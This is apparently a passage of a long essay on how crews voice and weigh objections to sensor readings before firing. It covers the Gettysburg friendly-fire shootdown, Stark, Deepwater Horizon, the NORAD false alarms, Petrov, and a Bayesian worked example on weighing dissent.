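Before the jets came into view, operators on Gettysburg already lacked much of the information they needed to doubt a reading. The cruiser was responsible for the air defence of the group around the carrier Harry S. Truman, but it had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen, according to The War Zone. Not every unit involved had received the air wing's defence briefing. Marine Corps Times, drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that Link 16, the data link that ships and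 jets use to share tracks, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m.

The Houthis responded to the strikes sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders reassigned some strike jets to defend the ships against drones and missiles. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern. He was concerned about the plan, not a sensor reading, but his call shows that even the captain could question a decision that evening without stopping it.

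Some radio messages went unacknowledged as the aircraft returned, and observers on Gettysburg came to believe that all the friendly jets had landed. Around the same time, the watch changed in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the returning jets appeared as unknown contacts to the new operators, who had not heard of the IFF faults. An operator who believed that every friendly jet was on deck would conclude that an unidentified object flying towards the carrier was not friendly, and the lack of an IFF reply would seem to confirm it. To object, an operator would have had to question either the count of aircraft or the IFF.

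At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, already 22 December in the Red Sea, the strike group's military lawyer noticed "blue tracks", which indicate friendly aircraft, on what the display had shown as a cruise missile. Then a voice on a radio circuit said, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that Gettysburg might be firing at its own side. According to Marine Corps Times, the battle watch captain, who was running the watch, gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The Navy has a codeword for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but commanders recognised the danger too late for it to save the first jet.

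The ship launched both missiles within about one of those five minutes, so only an order within seconds of the first launch could have prevented the second. Investigators nevertheless concluded that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second launch, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The later minutes still mattered because Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet, although it did not fire.

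| Doubt | How far it got |
|---|---|
| The IFF is unreliable | Several watchstanders knew, but neither the ship's leaders nor the next watch were properly aware |
| Some of our jets may still be flying | Observers on Gettysburg believed that all had landed |
| These contacts look friendly | Several pieces of data pointed that way, but no public account has anyone on the cruiser saying so before the first launch |
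| The "missile" has turned blue | The strike group's lawyer saw it; it is unclear whom the lawyer told |
| Gettysburg is shooting at friendly jets | People said so by radio, and the crew ignored or did not hear the calls to cease fire |

The radio calls are the only clear case of an objection that people raised and the team then lost. A compulsory reply, such as repeating "cease fire" back to the caller, would have shown within seconds whether anyone had heard. Passing on the IFF warning required only a sentence when the watch changed. Neither measure would have helped with the belief that all the jets had landed, because nobody on Gettysburg is known to have questioned it. The Navy blacked out much of the report before releasing it, so the hidden passages may record such an objection.

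Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators faulted people at every level for missing warning signs or not voicing concerns, but put most of the blame on the captain. The criticism is fair to the watchstanders who knew of the IFF fault, but less fair to those who had just taken over. Investigators also said "physiological and psychological factors" may have weakened the watchstanders' grasp of events.

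According to Task & Purpose, the investigators found that watchstanders across the group had failed to apply forceful backup "as expected, trained on, and certified". Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, took some of the responsibility. He wrote that an accurate assessment of the group's risks "would have inspired a questioning attitude and more effective backup".

The Navy found the IFF software problem on other ships besides cruisers. Officials told The War Zone that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting the Aegis system and had started 15 training initiatives. Crews trained to speak up also need someone they can check their doubts with. CAPSS (2026), an Indian air-power institute, compares Gettysburg with an earlier friendly-fire case involving a Patriot missile battery, in which a Royal Air Force board found that the crew lacked the communications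 equipment to see the wider air picture. Gettysburg's crew, by contrast, could have asked the carrier whether all its jets had landed.

### Rank and silence

Airlines have dealt for decades with subordinates who don't speak up. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which crew errors played a part. In 31 of them, a crew member had failed to adequately monitor or challenge another's error. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents. Captains and first officers usually share the flying, so this suggests that first officers hesitate to correct captains. It doesn't prove it, because a captain may also take the controls when a flight becomes difficult.

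Rank also affects how people phrase a correction. Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu, who studied how airline pilots challenge errors, found that captains tended to use commands and first officers tended to hint. A speaker who hints risks little by being wrong, but a busy captain can miss the hint. A junior sailor who says "That's a funny speed for a missile" may be making a serious objection that sounds like conversation.

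A direct question can fail too, if the wrong person answers it. In the US Naval Safety Command's account of a mistaken missile firing, a crew member rightly questioned whether the event was real. The target-acquisition operator, who knew no more than the crew member, answered, "Yes, this is real world", without checking with the tactical action officer. Soon afterwards, one of the sailors preparing the launcher heard jets getting ready to take off, which seemed to confirm the answer.

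### A challenge in thirty seconds

In the 1990s, Robert Besco, a retired airline captain, proposed a series of increasingly firm challenges for co-pilots to use. Trainers usually teach it as PACE: probe, alert, challenge, emergency action. The speaker starts with a question, then names the problem, then disagrees openly and proposes an alternative, and finally acts or calls for action to prevent harm.

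Airlines and hospitals also teach a two-challenge rule. In a cockpit, a pilot who gets no adequate answer to two challenges treats the other pilot as incapacitated and takes control. In a hospital, a nurse or junior doctor states the concern at least twice and, if that fails, takes it to someone more senior. A console operator on a warship cannot take command, so an unanswered challenge has to go to someone with authority to halt the firing.

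The wording below is an illustration for a case like Gettysburg's, with an invented track number. TAO is the tactical action officer.

| Seconds | Step | What the operator could say |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Probe | "TAO, are all our jets on deck?" |
| 5–13 | Alert | "Track 7012 may be ours. It's on the landing path, and our IFF is faulty." |
| 13–22 | Challenge | "Captain, I don't think 7012 is a missile. Recommend we hold and ask the carrier." |
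| 22–30 | Emergency action | "Hold fire on 7012. Possible friendly. Hold fire." |

These lines take about 18 seconds when spoken briskly, leaving 12 for replies. An operator with only ten seconds should skip the question and begin with the challenge. The drill also depends on what the operator knows, and Gettysburg's new watch did not know enough to mention the IFF.

Each line names the track or asks a question a colleague can answer with a fact. "Are you sure?" would be a worse probe, because the easiest reply is "yes". The challenge also names a check, so the captain does not have to think of one while deciding whether to fire.

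The captain also needs scripted replies that answer the objection in a few seconds, such as "Checking" or "Heard, it came from the Yemeni coast, firing." A raised hand or "roger" doesn't answer it. The reply that ends in "firing" overrides the objection, which is a proper way to end the drill. The operator is entitled to a reason, though not to agreement, and should then stop objecting unless there is new information.

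That limit matters because some objections will be wrong. A subsonic cruise missile covers about five miles in thirty seconds. On a night when the Houthis were firing real ones, a sailor who argued for the full thirty seconds could have made the ship miss its best chance to intercept one. The crew can keep preparing to fire during the exchange, so that a mistaken objection delays the launch as little as possible.

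### Whether the training works

Hospitals have run the more direct tests. In *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule* (2009), May Pian-Smith and colleagues put 40 trainee anaesthetists through simulated operations in which senior doctors and nurses did things that deserved a challenge. After a discussion that taught the rule, the trainees challenged other doctors more often and more effectively, but did no better with nurses. The study had no comparison group without the teaching, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from trainees guessing the purpose of the exercise.

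In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016), Daniel Raemer and colleagues used a stronger design, randomly assigning 71 practising anaesthetists to a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. Those who took the workshop first did not speak up significantly more than those who took it afterwards. A trial of that size could miss a modest improvement but should have detected a large one.

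The participants' reasons for staying silent included uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and worry about the reaction. Uncertainty is probably the greatest obstacle with sensor data, because an operator who doubts a radar contact can seldom be sure. A captain can make it easier for unsure operators to speak by asking them before the watch to report doubts in the form "possible friendly", and by answering the first few without irritation, even those that turn out to be wrong.

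Aviation has much more experience with such training but no clearer proof that it works. *Does Crew Resource Management Training Work?* (Eduardo Salas and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 28 evaluations of the teamwork courses through which airlines and others teach crews to challenge errors. Participants generally liked the courses, but the effects on their learning and behaviour were mixed, and the review could not establish whether the courses made organisations safer. Airline accidents are too rare for a normal trial to detect a change in their number.

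These results, together with the example of the Truman group's certified crews, suggest that certification in forceful backup is weak evidence that a crew will use it. A navy could test this directly in an exercise by having instructors put a false identity on a friendly aircraft and time how long it takes for somebody to object and for the captain to answer. The instructors would also have to include some genuine attackers with odd-looking tracks, because otherwise a crew could get a perfect score by objecting to everything.

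## Working out how much an objection should count

A captain who hears an objection must decide how much weight to give it. In his endorsement of the Vincennes investigation for the U.S. Department of Defense, Admiral Crowe wrote that commanders "have to go with the weight of evidence". That phrase has an exact meaning in probability theory. Nobody can do the calculations during an attack, and most of the inputs are guesses, but a crew that works through the calculations beforehand can learn which kinds of objection should change a decision.

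### Multiplying the odds

Suppose an approaching aircraft is either hostile or civil. Before seeing any sensor data, the captain has some idea of how likely each is, called the prior. The prior is easiest to write as odds, the chance that the aircraft is hostile divided by the chance that it is civil. A 20% chance that it is hostile means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25.

Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio: how much more probable that evidence is if the aircraft is hostile than if it is civil. A ratio above 1 makes a hostile aircraft more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing. For a machine and an operator, the rule is:

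final odds = prior odds × machine's ratio × operator's ratio, given the machine's output

To derive it, write H for hostile, C for civil, M for the machine's alarm and O for the operator's remark. The chance that all of H, M and O are true is P(H) × P(M | H) × P(O | M, H), where the bar means "given". The chance of the same alarm and the same remark about a civil aircraft is P(C) × P(M | C) × P(O | M, C). Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds:

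P(H | M, O) ÷ P(C | M, O) = [P(H) ÷ P(C)] × [P(M | H) ÷ P(M | C)] × [P(O | M, H) ÷ P(O | M, C)]

The last bracket is the weight of the objection. It depends on what the operator's remark adds once the captain knows what the machine reported.

### An invented example

The numbers below are made up, except for 290, the number of people on the airliner that USS Vincennes shot down. Before any alarm, the aircraft has a 20% chance of being hostile, which is odds of 0.25. The ship's software is nine times as likely to raise an alarm for a hostile aircraft as for a civil one, so an alarm raises the odds to 2.25, or a 69% chance (2.25 ÷ 3.25).

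An operator who has been listening to air traffic control, which the software doesn't use, now says the aircraft is civil. She would say this 20% of the time if it were hostile and 70% of the time if it were civil. The ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29, which lowers the odds that the aircraft is hostile to 0.64, a 39% chance.

Whether 39% is low enough to hold fire depends on what each mistake would cost. Call the loss from a false alarm F, the loss from a miss L, and the chance that the aircraft is hostile p. If the captain fires, the expected loss is (1 − p) × F. If he holds fire, it is p × L. Firing is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

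p > F ÷ (F + L)

With 290 lives at stake in a false alarm and 400 in a miss, the threshold for firing is 290 ÷ 690, or 42%, so the operator's objection changes the decision. If she had only reread the display the software had already used, her objection might have a ratio of 0.8, and the captain should still fire.

| What the captain knows | Odds | Chance of hostile | Decision at a 42% threshold |
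|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 0.25 | 20% | Hold |
| Machine's alarm | 2.25 | 69% | Fire |
| Alarm, then "civil" from an independent source | 0.64 | 39% | Hold |
| Alarm, then "civil" from the same display | 1.80 | 64% | Fire |

A captain can also ask how good an objection would have to be. Here its ratio must be below 0.32, so the operator must be about three times as likely to say "civil" about an airliner as about an attacker. This standard is realistic. The West Point cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, so if they made both kinds of error equally often, a cadet's "friendly" would have a ratio of 0.30 and just meet it. On the same assumption, the judgments of the members of the public, who were right 52% of the time, would have a ratio of 0.92 and should change almost nothing. However, identifying a radar track may be harder than identifying a picture.

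Rereading a display should count for little only when the captain already knows what it shows. The captain of the Vincennes didn't, so an operator who reread the altitude would have been checking the crew's reports rather than the radar, and her answer should have counted for a great deal.

An operator's silence can also be evidence. If the operator in the example would stay silent 30% of the time about a civil aircraft and 80% of the time about a hostile one, her silence has a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.3, which raises the chance of a hostile aircraft from 69% to 86%. But if sailors keep their doubts to themselves, the ratio is close to 1, and a captain who takes their silence for agreement will be too confident.

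### When three reports are one

If three operators say "civil" and each has an independent and equally good source, the captain should multiply the odds of a hostile aircraft by 0.29 three times, which lowers the chance to 5%. But if the second and third operators heard the first and repeated her, the chance stays at 39%. They would have repeated her whether the aircraft was hostile or civil, so each repetition has a ratio of 1.

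The same goes for reports of danger, such as the "descending" reports on Vincennes.

Most real crews fall somewhere between copying and independence. Suppose the second operator repeats the first eight times in ten and otherwise makes up his own mind, with the same accuracy as before. The ratio for his agreement is then:

(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.84 ÷ 0.94 = 0.89

So his agreement is very weak evidence. If he contradicts her, however, he can't have been copying her, and his remark keeps its full ratio. A captain therefore has reason to give more weight to one person who disagrees with the group than to one more who agrees with it. This assumes the dissenter is as accurate as anyone else, which is not true of someone looking at the wrong track.

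The quickest way to work out how much an objection should count is to ask each person, "What are you looking at?" If someone answers, "I heard it on the net", the captain can ignore that report and go back to whoever said it first.

### What a delay costs

The captain also has a third choice, which is to wait for a check. After the alarm and before any objection, the chance that the aircraft is hostile is 69%. If he fires at once, the expected loss is 0.31 × 290, or 89 lives.

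Now suppose he can order a check that gives the right answer 90% of the time for both kinds of aircraft, and that he will do what it indicates. Call q the chance that a hostile aircraft strikes before the answer arrives. Waiting can go wrong in two ways (the figures use unrounded probabilities):

- The aircraft is hostile, and it either strikes first or the check wrongly clears it. The expected loss is 0.69 × 400 × (q + 0.1 × (1 − q)), which comes to 27.7 + 249.2q.
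- The aircraft is civil and the check wrongly condemns it. The expected loss is 0.31 × 290 × 0.1, or 8.9.

These add up to 36.6 + 249.2q, which is less than 89.2 when q is below 52.6 ÷ 249.2, or about 21%. The captain should therefore wait for the check unless he thinks a hostile aircraft has more than about a 21% chance of striking first.

An objection too weak to stop the shot can still justify a check. The same steps give a limit of 29% instead of 21% after an objection from the operator who only reread the display. The independent objection already makes holding fire the better choice, so the captain loses nothing by checking while he holds.

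But the check has to be accurate enough to change his mind. Before any objection, a check that is right less than about 76% of the time would leave the chance that the aircraft is hostile above 42%, even after a "civil" result. He would fire either way, so waiting would be a pure loss.

The risk of waiting also depends on the aircraft's distance. While the aircraft is too far away to hit the ship, q is close to zero. On Vincennes, a check at 34 miles would have carried almost no risk. At 12 miles, by Crowe's account, a real attacker could already have been within missile range, so the same check could have been dangerous.

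### The Stark, where the warning was true

These calculations can support firing as easily as holding fire. On 17 May 1987, the frigate USS Stark had more than an hour's warning of the Iraqi fighter that attacked it. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation report, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released, describes how the crew discounted another American ship's repeated radio reports that the fighter was flying a "ship attack profile". The watch on Stark accepted the fighter's reported position but doubted the reported attack profile. They assumed the aircraft would pass no closer than 11 nautical miles and got ready to collect data for a routine report.

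At about 9:02 p.m. a radar operator told the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, that the fighter would pass within four miles of the ship. A minute later, with the fighter 43 miles away, the operator asked permission to send the standard radio warning. Moncrief answered, "No, wait". At 9:05 the fighter turned towards the ship and nobody noticed. It launched its first missile at 9:07, before the ship had radioed it, and two missiles hit at 9:09. Stark never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure.

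Moncrief had some reason for his doubt. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article on the attack, Iraq had flown 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. Counting only attacks on American warships puts the prior below 1%, while counting every ship hit puts it at about one in eight. The larger figure was probably the better guide, because the crew's briefers had rated a deliberate attack on a US warship as unlikely but had called indiscriminate attack a significant danger, and a pilot who doesn't know what he is shooting at can't choose to spare Americans. For this reason, US ships were supposed to identify themselves to unknown aircraft. Moncrief put off the radio call that would have justified his confidence.

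He also had options besides firing and waiting. The formula for the firing threshold works for any action, and a false alarm does very little harm when the action is a radio call or arming the launchers for chaff, the metal strips that confuse a missile's radar. If a miss is 400 times as harmful as a needless radio call, the threshold for calling is 1 ÷ 401, or about 0.25%, so even someone who strongly doubted that the fighter meant harm should have radioed it.

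The U.S. Naval Institute article reports that the destroyer USS Coontz had taken such precautions with another Iraqi fighter three days earlier. When the aircraft came within 39 miles, the crew asked it to identify itself, turned the ship so that its weapons could be aimed at it, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned towards the ship and may never have meant to, but the crew lost nothing by preparing.

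It is less certain that the same steps would have saved Stark. Sharp concluded that the ship's combat system, properly used, could have prevented the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, however, the ship's sensors may not have given timely warning of the missiles, which may also have approached along the edge of its anti-missile gun's blind zone. One operator had silenced the audible missile alarm because it went off too easily, a common response when real threats are very rare.

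### Deepwater Horizon, where someone explained the warning away

On the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, in the Gulf of Mexico, the sensor data was correct and an experienced man objected to it. On 20 April 2010 the crew ran a negative pressure test to check whether the cement at the bottom of a new well had sealed off the oil and gas. In this test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well and watches for anything leaking in. If the pressure rises again, the seal has failed.

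The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the US national commission on the disaster describes the test step by step. The crew could read the pressure on two pipes, the drill pipe and the kill line, and the two readings should have matched. They bled pressure off the drill pipe three times, and each time it built up again, finally to 1,400 pounds per square inch. The kill line showed no pressure, and nothing flowed from it for half an hour.

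BP's representatives on the rig, Don Vidrine and Robert Kaluza, were worried by the 1,400 psi reading. They and a BP trainee later said that Jason Anderson, a supervisor with the drilling contractor Transocean, had attributed it to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud pressed down on a rubber seal and passed pressure into the well below. By their account, Anderson said this happened all the time, and the driller said he had seen it before. Vidrine kept talking about the reading for so long that, he later said, the crew found it "humorous". The group eventually accepted the test as a success. The well blew out that evening, killing 11 men, including Anderson and the driller, who never gave their own accounts of the discussion.

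Anderson was a respected colleague, and his one-sentence explanation was enough to cancel the crew's best evidence because it changed one number in the odds rule. A reading of 1,400 is almost impossible in a sealed well, so its ratio in favour of a leak is enormous. If the bladder effect were real, the reading would be ordinary in a sealed well too, and the ratio would fall to about 1.

The crew had already run a test of that claim. The *Chief Counsel's Report* notes that even if a bladder effect existed, the pressure would have gone once the crew bled it off, but it came back. Every industry expert the commission's investigators consulted said there was no such effect. The zero pressure on the other pipe, the kill line, also had an ordinary explanation. The crew had pumped in an unusually thick fluid that its supplier had warned could congeal in narrow openings, and some of it had probably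 leaked to where it could block the line.

The driller's support was weaker evidence than it seemed, because he and Anderson worked on the same crew and may have picked up the same belief. Kaluza later reasoned that if Anderson had seen the effect so often, it must be real. Shortly before 9 p.m., Vidrine discussed the test by phone with Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer in Houston. According to notes from BP's later interview with Hafle, he replied that a correctly arranged test can't show pressure in one pipe and none in the other. Vidrine said he was satisfied, and the work went on.

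Here almost every input to the rule favoured stopping. Repeating the test would have taken time, but a blowout could kill everyone on board, and no attacker could strike during the wait. Because the possible losses were so unequal, even a small chance of a leak should have been enough reason to stop.

### What a crew can use instead of the sums

The worked example looks more precise than any real decision could be. If its prior had been just over 22% instead of 20%, the captain should have fired despite the independent objection, and no captain can estimate a prior that finely. The prior depends on which past cases he counts, as it did on Stark. The machine's ratio comes, at best, from trials in other waters, and few navies could say how often a particular operator is right when she contradicts the machine.

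The losses are just as uncertain. The example assumes that every shot stops an attacker and that every attacker left alone kills all 400 people on the ship. If a hit killed 37, as on Stark, the threshold would rise from 42% to 89%, and the captain should have held fire even before anyone objected. Counting lives can also give absurd answers in the other direction. If firing would kill one Iraqi pilot and a hit would kill 37 sailors, the threshold is under 3%, so a captain who thought each attack flight had a one-in-eight chance of hitting his ship would have had to shoot at all of them. This calculation leaves out the political damage of shooting at a country that was close to being an ally, and a captain's special duty to his own crew.

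The ranking holds despite this uncertainty. An objection based on a new source outweighs one based on the same display, and one that only repeats another person's objection adds no weight. Precautions that risk little need much less evidence than a missile launch. A crew can turn these principles into rules before the watch begins, for example: "If anyone reports 'civil' from a source we haven't used, we hold and check, unless the aircraft is inside 10 miles or has fired."

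On the Deepwater Horizon, nobody had worked out what pressures to expect in the negative test or how much fluid should come back, and the written plans had no standard for passing and no steps for a failure. "We didn't talk about what if the negative test fails", Kaluza told investigators. The *Chief Counsel's Report* recommends putting all of these in the procedure. If the procedure had included the rule "any pressure that returns means failure", Vidrine would not have had to out-argue Anderson, because Anderson would have had to argue against the rule.

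A threshold agreed beforehand can also do harm, as did the directive that made crews label almost everything from Iran "assumed enemy", which helped make an airliner a target. Even a good rule may go unused. Stark's orders already told the crew to ask a potentially hostile aircraft for its identity and not to stop at one step, but the operator who wanted to make the call had to ask first. With standing permission, he could have sent the warning at 43 miles without being delayed by Moncrief's doubt.

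## Checking the evidence and holding fire in the time left

An objection gives the decision-maker something to check. The check is most useful when it is independent, meaning it does not share the original reading's sensor, software or human source. The US missile warning system provides well-documented examples. In 1979 and 1980 it several times reported attacks that were not happening, and duty officers had minutes to decide whether to believe the reports.

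### How duty officers tested a warning

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, processed the warning data and sent the results to three other command posts: one belonging to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, one in the Pentagon, and a reserve post in Maryland. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that satellites would detect the heat of a missile's motor soon after launch, and ground radars would pick up the missile itself minutes later. A natural heat source that fools a satellite does not appear on radar.

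The satellites and Pave Paws, a radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles, also sent their data straight to all four posts. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's count with data that had not passed through NORAD's computers. The northern radars for detecting intercontinental missiles sent data only to NORAD, so SAC could check NORAD's reports from them against satellite data but not against data straight from the radars.

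When data were ambiguous, the posts held a conference call, which had three levels:

- *Missile display conference.* Duty officers compared what they saw, and NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. From January 1979 to June 1980 they held 147 of these for possible threats to North America, as well as 3,703 routine ones.
- *Threat assessment conference.* More senior people joined, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and forces took early steps to survive an attack. Hart and Goldwater counted four in the same eighteen months.
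- *Missile attack conference.* The president joined. Nobody had ever convened one.

A doubtful reading could thus get more attention without anyone having to decide at once whether it was true.

### A training scenario and a failed chip

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Test data had entered the live warning computers, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. According to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account, which White House military aide William Odom attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing.

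Brown put the time from the first alarm to a firm conclusion at under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off in the meantime, and so did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board.

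The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a faulty chip in the communications equipment. To keep its lines open, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. At about 2:26 a.m. SAC's display showed two missiles, and soon afterwards 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but within two minutes SAC had still sent its bomber crews to start their engines.

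Brown's memorandum to President Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), describes the next half hour. Six minutes after the first false number, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's display began to show 200 and then 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all landed already. The conference ended 32 minutes after the alarm began.

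Hart and Goldwater list three observations that convinced the posts the data were false. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Only the lack of sensor detection was an independent check. Comparing displays worked because the chip inserted its twos at random. It would probably have failed in November, when the same training scenario appeared on the screens at SAC and the Pentagon together. Telephoning NORAD, which helped in June, would have been less useful in November because NORAD's own display was showing the attack. The direct sensor data correctly showed no attack both times.

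Four other alarms from the period needed different checks. Odom recorded three of them in *Daily Report Item* (1978), *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), and *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980).

| Date | Warning | What contradicted it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June 1978 | A computer error at one radar site | Sensors that should have seen an attack earlier had reported nothing | 7 minutes |
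| 3 October 1979 | A missile heading for the sea off Oregon | No second radar confirmed it, and the predicted impact time was passing | 4 or 5 minutes left when Odom joined the call |
| 9 November 1979 | Over 200 missiles | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Under 6 or about 8 minutes |
| 14 March 1980 | Real Soviet launches that might reach North America | The missiles landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East | 5 minutes |
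| 3 June 1980 | 2, then 200, then 2,020 missiles | No sensor detections, and displays that disagreed | 32 minutes |
| 6 June 1980 | 2,000 missiles at SAC, 6 at the Pentagon | The same | 17 minutes until SAC's alert ended |

In October 1979 NORAD kept repeating that it had "high confidence in the system". The radar had detected a real object, a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Operators can be confident that a sensor is working and still not know what it has detected. In March 1980 a second sensor would only have confirmed that missiles were flying, so the officers needed to know where the missiles would land.

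### What checking cost

Brown wrote that the duty officers on 3 June suspected a false alarm from the beginning, but they spent much of the half hour looking for its source. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater describe as a way to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no attack. Under the procedure, this higher level of conference also required preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off, and the aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. A crew needs a way to announce "false alarm, stand down" without also setting off the next stage of an alert.

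Hart and Goldwater defended SAC's decision to start its engines. The bombers would have had only minutes to escape a real attack, and starting an engine does not commit anyone to dropping a bomb. The Air Force still changed the rule that SAC's duty officer had to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first. This avoids some needless alerts but shortens the warning by a few seconds.

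NORAD also changed the message it used to test its lines, so that it no longer looked like a warning with the numbers missing. It added a display that let its staff see what it was sending to the other posts, which they previously could not do. GAO reported that the Air Force had spent $16 million on a separate test centre to keep training data out of the live computers. After 3 June NORAD installed a software change to catch the error, but on 6 June, while its engineers were trying to reproduce the fault, the false numbers reached SAC again.

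Accounts differ on how close these alarms came to disaster. GAO wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", while Hart and Goldwater insisted that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war. They could both be right, since a diplomatic crisis can begin without anyone preparing to launch. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter of a "tremendous danger". According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan thought officers might have reacted more strongly during a crisis, or if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test. Such a coincidence is easy to imagine, given the launches in March 1980.

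Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same controllers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. The record cannot show this, because it contains no real attack. An officer who dismissed every warning out of habit would have the same perfect score as one who checked each warning carefully.

### What is known about Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported missile launches from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the warning bunker south of Moscow (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). He correctly judged the alarm false. Much of the evidence for how he reached that judgement is his own later account. According to Podvig (2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*), documents on Soviet accidents are almost non-existent, and most information comes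 from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov later said his main reason was that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. Real missiles would not have come within radar range in the first minutes, so the lack of radar detections became strong evidence only later. His argument about the number of missiles did not depend on a sensor. It was a good reason to doubt a mass attack, but a weaker reason to doubt a small strike aimed at the country's leaders.

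According to Podvig, Petrov looked for visual confirmation of a launch and then reported to a higher command centre that the alarm was false. In some popular versions, he kept the alarm to himself. The difference matters because superiors can check a warning and make the decision themselves if an officer forwards it with his objection, but not if he hides it.

It is also unclear whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Podvig explains that Soviet planners had considered launching missiles on warning alone and rejected the idea. The leaders could respond to an apparent attack by issuing a preliminary command, which made it technically possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the officers had followed that procedure, a false alarm would not have led to a launch, because no warheads would have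 exploded. Petrov's judgement was still valuable because it gave his superiors a reason not to begin preparations in a very tense year, and nobody knows how they would have reacted without it.

### Listing the evidence against

Several sources can agree without establishing who the target is. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan when radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gunners confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and one by a ricochet. Ramos (2026) writes in *We Shot the Wrong People* that every input pointed in the same direction. But evidence that enemies were nearby and that somebody was moving did not show that the people moving were enemies. Ramos thinks that software able to flag contradictions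 might have changed the outcome, though he opposes letting it make the decision.

After Vincennes shot down the airliner, the US Navy funded research on that kind of help under the name Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). In *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (1996), George Kaempf, Gary Klein and colleagues analysed how naval officers had handled past incidents. The officers usually recognised a situation from familiar features and seldom compared courses of action. When the features did not fit, some built a story to explain them. Recognition is fast, but it gives an officer no particular reason to look for contrary evidence.

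The TADMUS researchers built an experimental display to supply that evidence. One panel plotted a track's height and speed over time, so that a captain could see a climb without asking for two readings. Another took a possible identity and listed the evidence for it, the evidence against it and the assumptions needed to keep believing it. On Vincennes, the list for an F-14 might have looked like this:

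- *For:* it took off from a military airfield, it is approaching the ship, it has not answered the radio, and one query returned a military code.
- *Against:* it is climbing, and a repeated query returned only a civilian code.
- *Assumptions:* the military code came from this aircraft, and its pilot is now pretending to be a civilian.

Anyone reading the assumptions would see that the identification depended heavily on a single reply, but the panel could not have shown that the reply came from another aircraft. The evidence in such a list comes from the ship's own sensors and tracks, so the list helps a crew notice a contradiction but is not an independent check.

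Richard Kelly, Jeffrey Morrison and Susan Hutchins tested the display in *Impact of Naturalistic Decision Support on Tactical Situation Awareness* (1996). Eight expert navy teams worked through simulated encounters with and without the new display added to their usual equipment. With the display, they identified more of the critical contacts early, spent less time asking each other to clarify the situation and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. Less clarifying talk would also leave more room on the circuits for objections. These results do not establish that the display would prevent a crew from shooting at a harmless aircraft, and eight teams are too few to measure such a rare mistake.

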